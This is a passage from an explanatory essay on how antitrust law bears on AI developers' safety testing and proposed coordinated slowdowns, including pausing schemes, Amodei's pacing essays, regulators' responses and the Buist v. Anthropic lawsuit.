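Either way, the dismissals may have discouraged other employees from talking to assessors. Someone deciding whether to mention a worrying result will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs, and may not know exactly which rule they broke. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI's protocols, published five weeks after the dismissals, include a section on discussions with employees. Rules like these will help only if staff can tell in advance what is safe to say, and if the company keeps to them when an assessor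 learns something embarrassing.

### A rival or an independent tester

| | Rival developer | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Builds similar models and has its own private tests | Specialises in testing and can compare companies, but has fewer resources |
| Motive | Benefits from exposing faults, but expects its own models to face tests in return | Needs a reputation for accuracy, but also needs the company's permission to continue |
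| Confidentiality | Unlikely to see unreleased models | Can see internal data, but may be unable to publish it |
| Antitrust exposure | Low for released models, higher for product plans | Usually lower, unless it passes information between companies |

A rival's main advantage as an evaluator is that it has worked on the same engineering problems. OpenAI's researchers knew from their own models which attacks to try on Claude and how an automatic grader could mislead them. Independent organisations can hire people with similar experience, but they have to compete with the developers for them. Access also doesn't make up for weak testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made this point to TechCrunch, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

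A rival has little incentive to hide what it finds, since bad results for a competitor may win it customers. In a two-way exchange, though, each company can respond to a harsh report by publishing a harsher one, so both may choose milder tests. An independent assessor has no models of its own to protect, but a company could cut off its access after a critical report. Losing access to a frontier developer would seriously harm an organisation that exists to study such companies.

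Confidentiality is the strongest reason to prefer an independent assessor for unreleased models. If OpenAI had tested Opus 4 before its release, OpenAI would have learned about Anthropic's product plans. Sharing those plans with a competitor would also have created an antitrust risk, which testing a public model mostly avoids.

An assessor that works for several companies can create the same risk. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If it told one company how fast the other was progressing, even to explain a safety concern, it would be passing sensitive information between competitors. METR has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and both companies have to trust it to do so.

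The companies could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by giving their private tests to an assessor, much as nuclear utilities lend engineers to INPO's inspection teams. For example, OpenAI could give its best jailbreak tests to METR, which would run them on an unreleased Claude model and report the failures only to Anthropic. OpenAI wouldn't learn that a new model existed. Anthropic would learn about some of OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI would have to replace them occasionally, but it would have a reason to if Anthropic supplied tests in return.

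## Agreements to slow AI development

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each still decided alone what to build next and when to release it. Under an agreement to slow down, they would give up some of that freedom. Rivals can usually share a test or warn each other about an attack without revealing their product plans, because the safety benefit doesn't depend on competing less. In a joint slowdown, the benefit comes from competing less on new capabilities, so lawyers can't remove the limits on competition without also removing the benefit.

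The car makers in the smog and AdBlue cases agreed to hold back technology that made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would hold back capabilities they consider dangerous. An agreement among AI developers could therefore be much better for the public, although customers would wait longer for useful improvements. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a METR finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a six-month pause would postpone a nearly threefold increase in task length and give safety researchers that time to catch up.

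### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test triggers each pause. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and doesn't publish related research.
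3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and the developers add safeguards.
5. The developers resume work only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. A stops work, and the other developers hear about it. B was about to release a similar model and now has to stop too, although its model hasn't failed a test. C has no comparable model and carries on.

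If developer A pauses because its model failed a test, someone has to decide whether developer B's model is similar enough that B must pause too. A would want B to pause, because otherwise B could win A's customers. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome failing a test if the failure also stopped the leader. The scheme would therefore need someone other than the competitors to run the tests and interpret the results.

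Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers stop. The table gives Felstead's view of each under American law.

| Version | Why developers would stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | High, and possibly per se illegal |
| Common auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Lower than for a direct contract, but still serious |
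| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because it involves no agreement, but it may not achieve much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident the others would follow.

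A contract would deal with that problem, but a court could condemn it outright as an output restriction. Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard to defend.

If the developers used a common auditor, they would not need a contract with each other, but one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products. Felstead suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify for the legal protection that Congress gives standards bodies, though that protection might not cover the developers.

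Under the fourth version, developers that stop because the law requires it aren't conspiring with each other.

OpenAI has already made a promise that could lead to such an agreement. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an illegal output restriction. The promise is also vague. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the charter doesn't specify who would judge this or which projects would qualify.

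### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

A developer has little reason to stop if its rivals can secretly keep training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could gain $2 billion by cheating during a pause and would lose $5 billion if the others caught it. Cheating doesn't pay if

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

so the others need more than a 40% chance of catching it. With a penalty of only $1 billion, cheating would pay even if they were certain to catch it. A reliable pause therefore needs both inspections and serious consequences.

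Anthropic has also said, in an essay that Felstead quotes, that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

Felstead's main legal point is that these features also help prove an illegal agreement. Normally, a plaintiff has to piece together evidence that competitors reached an understanding. If developers had written down the trigger, reported their test results to each other and set a penalty for leaving, the plaintiff could show those documents to the court.

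The developers could reduce this risk by making vaguer promises, but then they would have less reason to trust each other. Each could also state publicly what it would do if the others did the same. Such statements are weak commitments, and a court might still treat one company's statement as an offer and another's as an acceptance.

### From a conditional promise to a request for a waiver

Anthropic published an essay by June 2026 on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

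On 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of several AI developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The published list has 1,171 employees, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. As *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained, they wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary but had not agreed to do so. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk slowing alone.

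Some politicians wanted the companies to go further without waiting for the federal government. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, five lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). This was in effect the pausing agreement that Felstead considers so risky, and the statement had no legal force, so it would not have protected a company that did what the lawmakers asked.

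On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that progress would still seem fast. He also recognised the antitrust problem and, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), suggested that the government could mediate talks between developers, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

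Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he didn't think they needed a waiver.

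Amodei and Altman may have disagreed less than these statements suggest. Lehane was probably right that existing law allowed the companies to discuss tests and audits, as they were doing for the planned standards body. Amodei needed a waiver because he also wanted developers to discuss how fast to advance.

### The government's response

On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, such companies want rules that keep new competitors out. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, didn't name Anthropic directly, and noted that the president would set federal AI policy.

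President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration later dismissed a request from AI companies as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Law360 reported that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This was a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations, and it explains some of the hostility.

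Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. Other developers could catch up if today's leaders slowed down alone, but if regulation also held the others back, the leaders could spend less on development and keep their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think its chief executive should decide how fast everyone develops AI.

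But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want the rules to cover every developer, because a slowdown that lets less careful companies take the lead could make everyone less safe. So asking for such rules doesn't reveal much about a company's motive. The details of its proposal would be better evidence, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to accept a fixed end date, inspections of its own work, or exemptions for smaller developers that pose little danger.

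### The case against the four developers

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country and are asking for a jury trial, treble damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

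People suing a cartel often struggle to find evidence because its members kept their agreement secret. The plaintiffs here rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public": Amodei made the offer in his essay, his competitors accepted it, and Lehane confirmed that they were already working together.

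They also try to use the discussion of a waiver against the companies. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew about the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows they went ahead on purpose. This argument is weak because careful companies ask whether a plan is legal before they carry it out, and they would ask less often if courts treated asking as evidence of guilt.

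As Stan notes, the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because a sincere motive wouldn't be a defense if a court considered the agreement per se illegal. They also say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could escape human control if society left its safety to private agreements between powerful companies. That argument is about who should control AI, and it is somewhat at odds with his clients' complaint that their chatbots will improve too slowly.

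The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on 19 September. By early December, there was no public sign of a formal answer from them or of a ruling.

### What the subscribers say they lost

The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Suppose, hypothetically, that an improvement worth $4 a month to each subscriber is delayed by three months. Each subscriber would lose $12. If 10 million subscribers were affected, the total loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million.

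To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show when the improvement would have arrived without the agreement. That would be hard even years later, because developers often delay models for technical reasons. It is harder still here because the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay. They have a better chance of getting an order against future conduct, because antitrust law lets a court act to prevent a threatened loss.

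Slower progress could plausibly harm customers. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of even a short delay. Supporters of a slowdown have to argue that it would prevent greater harm, and a court may refuse to consider that argument.

### Did they agree to anything?

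If Ford had publicly proposed in 1961 that every car maker wait a year before installing a pollution control, and its three main competitors had publicly agreed the same day, a court could easily have found a conspiracy, even without a contract or a private meeting.

The Supreme Court accepted similar evidence in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema operator had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Court found that the distributors had conspired, although nobody had proved that they discussed the plan with each other. It was enough that each distributor knew the others had been invited and then took part.

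This is the plaintiffs' best precedent, but the film distributors actually imposed the restrictions. Amodei's competitors welcomed his essay, which they could do without promising to slow down, and there is no public evidence that any of them did so because of it. They also don't appear to have settled how much slower to go, when to start or when to stop.

Altman's statement is ambiguous too. Right after welcoming consistent safety requirements, he said OpenAI would not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant joint tests or outside audits, which companies can develop without slowing down. Lehane also spoke of working on safety, which doesn't establish that the three companies had discussed the pace of development.

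What the companies do next may provide more evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a training delay. If Anthropic decided on the delay alone, it broke no antitrust law. But the plaintiffs could present the delay as the first sign that a company was carrying out the agreement. Anthropic's best reply would be records showing that it had its own reasons for the delay and hadn't discussed the timing with competitors.

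The judge will probably first have to decide whether the complaint is plausible enough to proceed. The confirmed talks give the plaintiffs a stronger case against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than parallel behaviour alone, which wasn't enough in *Twombly*. Their case against SpaceXAI is weaker, because Lehane didn't mention it as part of the talks. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages and meeting notes. They will probably struggle to win unless those records show that the companies discussed the pace of AI development.

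Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage legitimate safety work. If a plaintiff uses an essay and a few supportive posts as evidence of a conspiracy, company lawyers may advise executives to say less in public. Outsiders would then know less about what the companies were planning.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

Two months after the lawsuit, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many welcomed guidance. One thought a standards organisation could deal with the safety concerns under current law. Another wanted the agencies to promptly answer companies' requests for advice, while a third doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and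 warned of a slippery slope without it.

The Chamber is a business lobby, and many of its members would benefit from cheaper and better AI, so it has a reason to be wary of a slowdown. It also chose the experts and wrote the question. One of the two positions it offered them was that "an exemption or guidance" was needed, although an exemption is very different from guidance. One expert chose that position but supported only guidance.

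The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many held each view, so their reasons are more useful than the apparent majority. Together, the answers suggest that antitrust specialists with different politics distrust a special law for AI, but can't show how widely the profession shares that view.

### Rules for talking without a waiver

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. It proposes instead to structure the safety talks until Washington provides leadership. This assumes the conduct of the talks can be fixed now, whatever Congress does later.

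Two useful models are the SNP Consortium, which had an outside chairman, and the 1969 decree, which let car makers share ways of measuring pollution but barred them from agreeing on installation dates. AI developers could similarly discuss how to detect a dangerous capability, in meetings chaired by an outsider and attended by a lawyer, and publish a summary afterwards. They would not discuss training schedules or release dates, and each would decide alone what to do about a dangerous result.

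Such rules would make it easier to show that a meeting was about safety, but they would also rule out the discussion Amodei most wanted, about how much everyone should slow down. If a joint slowdown is necessary, better-organised conversations won't be enough.

### A waiver, guidance or a legal requirement

| | Waiver or exemption | Agency guidance | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how far to slow down | The developers | The developers | Congress or a regulator |
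| Protection from private lawsuits | Only if Congress provides it | None guaranteed | Yes, for doing what the law requires |
| Developers that refuse | Can carry on | Can carry on | Must comply if the law reaches them |
| Main danger | A cover for collusion | False reassurance | Badly chosen limits |

A waiver from the Justice Department and the FTC would not stop subscribers like those in *Buist* from suing. Congress could protect the companies from private lawsuits, as the Senate bill introduced in July would do for some agreements to delay AI development. But even a generous exemption wouldn't make a reluctant developer join, so the least willing company could still set the length of the delay.

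A waiver limited to conversations would be easier to justify, but companies that lawfully discussed the best moment to pause could still break the law by agreeing to it. They would also leave the meeting knowing more about each other's plans. To prevent this, the government could require an official to attend and keep a record, similar to Amodei's proposal that the government mediate.

Agency guidance would help most with ordinary safety work. The agencies were already considering new guidelines on collaboration, and Felstead wants them to explain when a pausing arrangement would fall under the rule of reason. That would give developers some idea of how to design one. Private plaintiffs could still sue a developer that carefully followed the guidance.

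Legislation would deal with the antitrust problem most completely. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Congress could require developers to stop development when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, and inspectors could check that they had stopped. Cheating would also be less attractive, because the penalty would no longer depend on competitors being willing to punish each other.

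*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November, along with voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of these principles, including outside testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to write. Lawmakers would have to choose a measurable quantity to limit, such as the computing power used in training, but a developer might make a model more capable without using more computing power. Limits that were too strict would delay useful medicines and software, while limits that were too loose would let companies claim that a dangerous model was safe because it was legal. The largest developers would also lobby over the details, and Ferguson's worry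 about rules that keep out competitors would apply too.

Even so, if a slowdown is worth having, a legal requirement seems better than a waiver. Elected officials would be accountable for the downsides of delay, and the limits would apply to developers that hadn't volunteered. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation. But an American law might not apply to developers in China, and one of Anthropic's own conditions for a useful pause is that developers in several countries take part.
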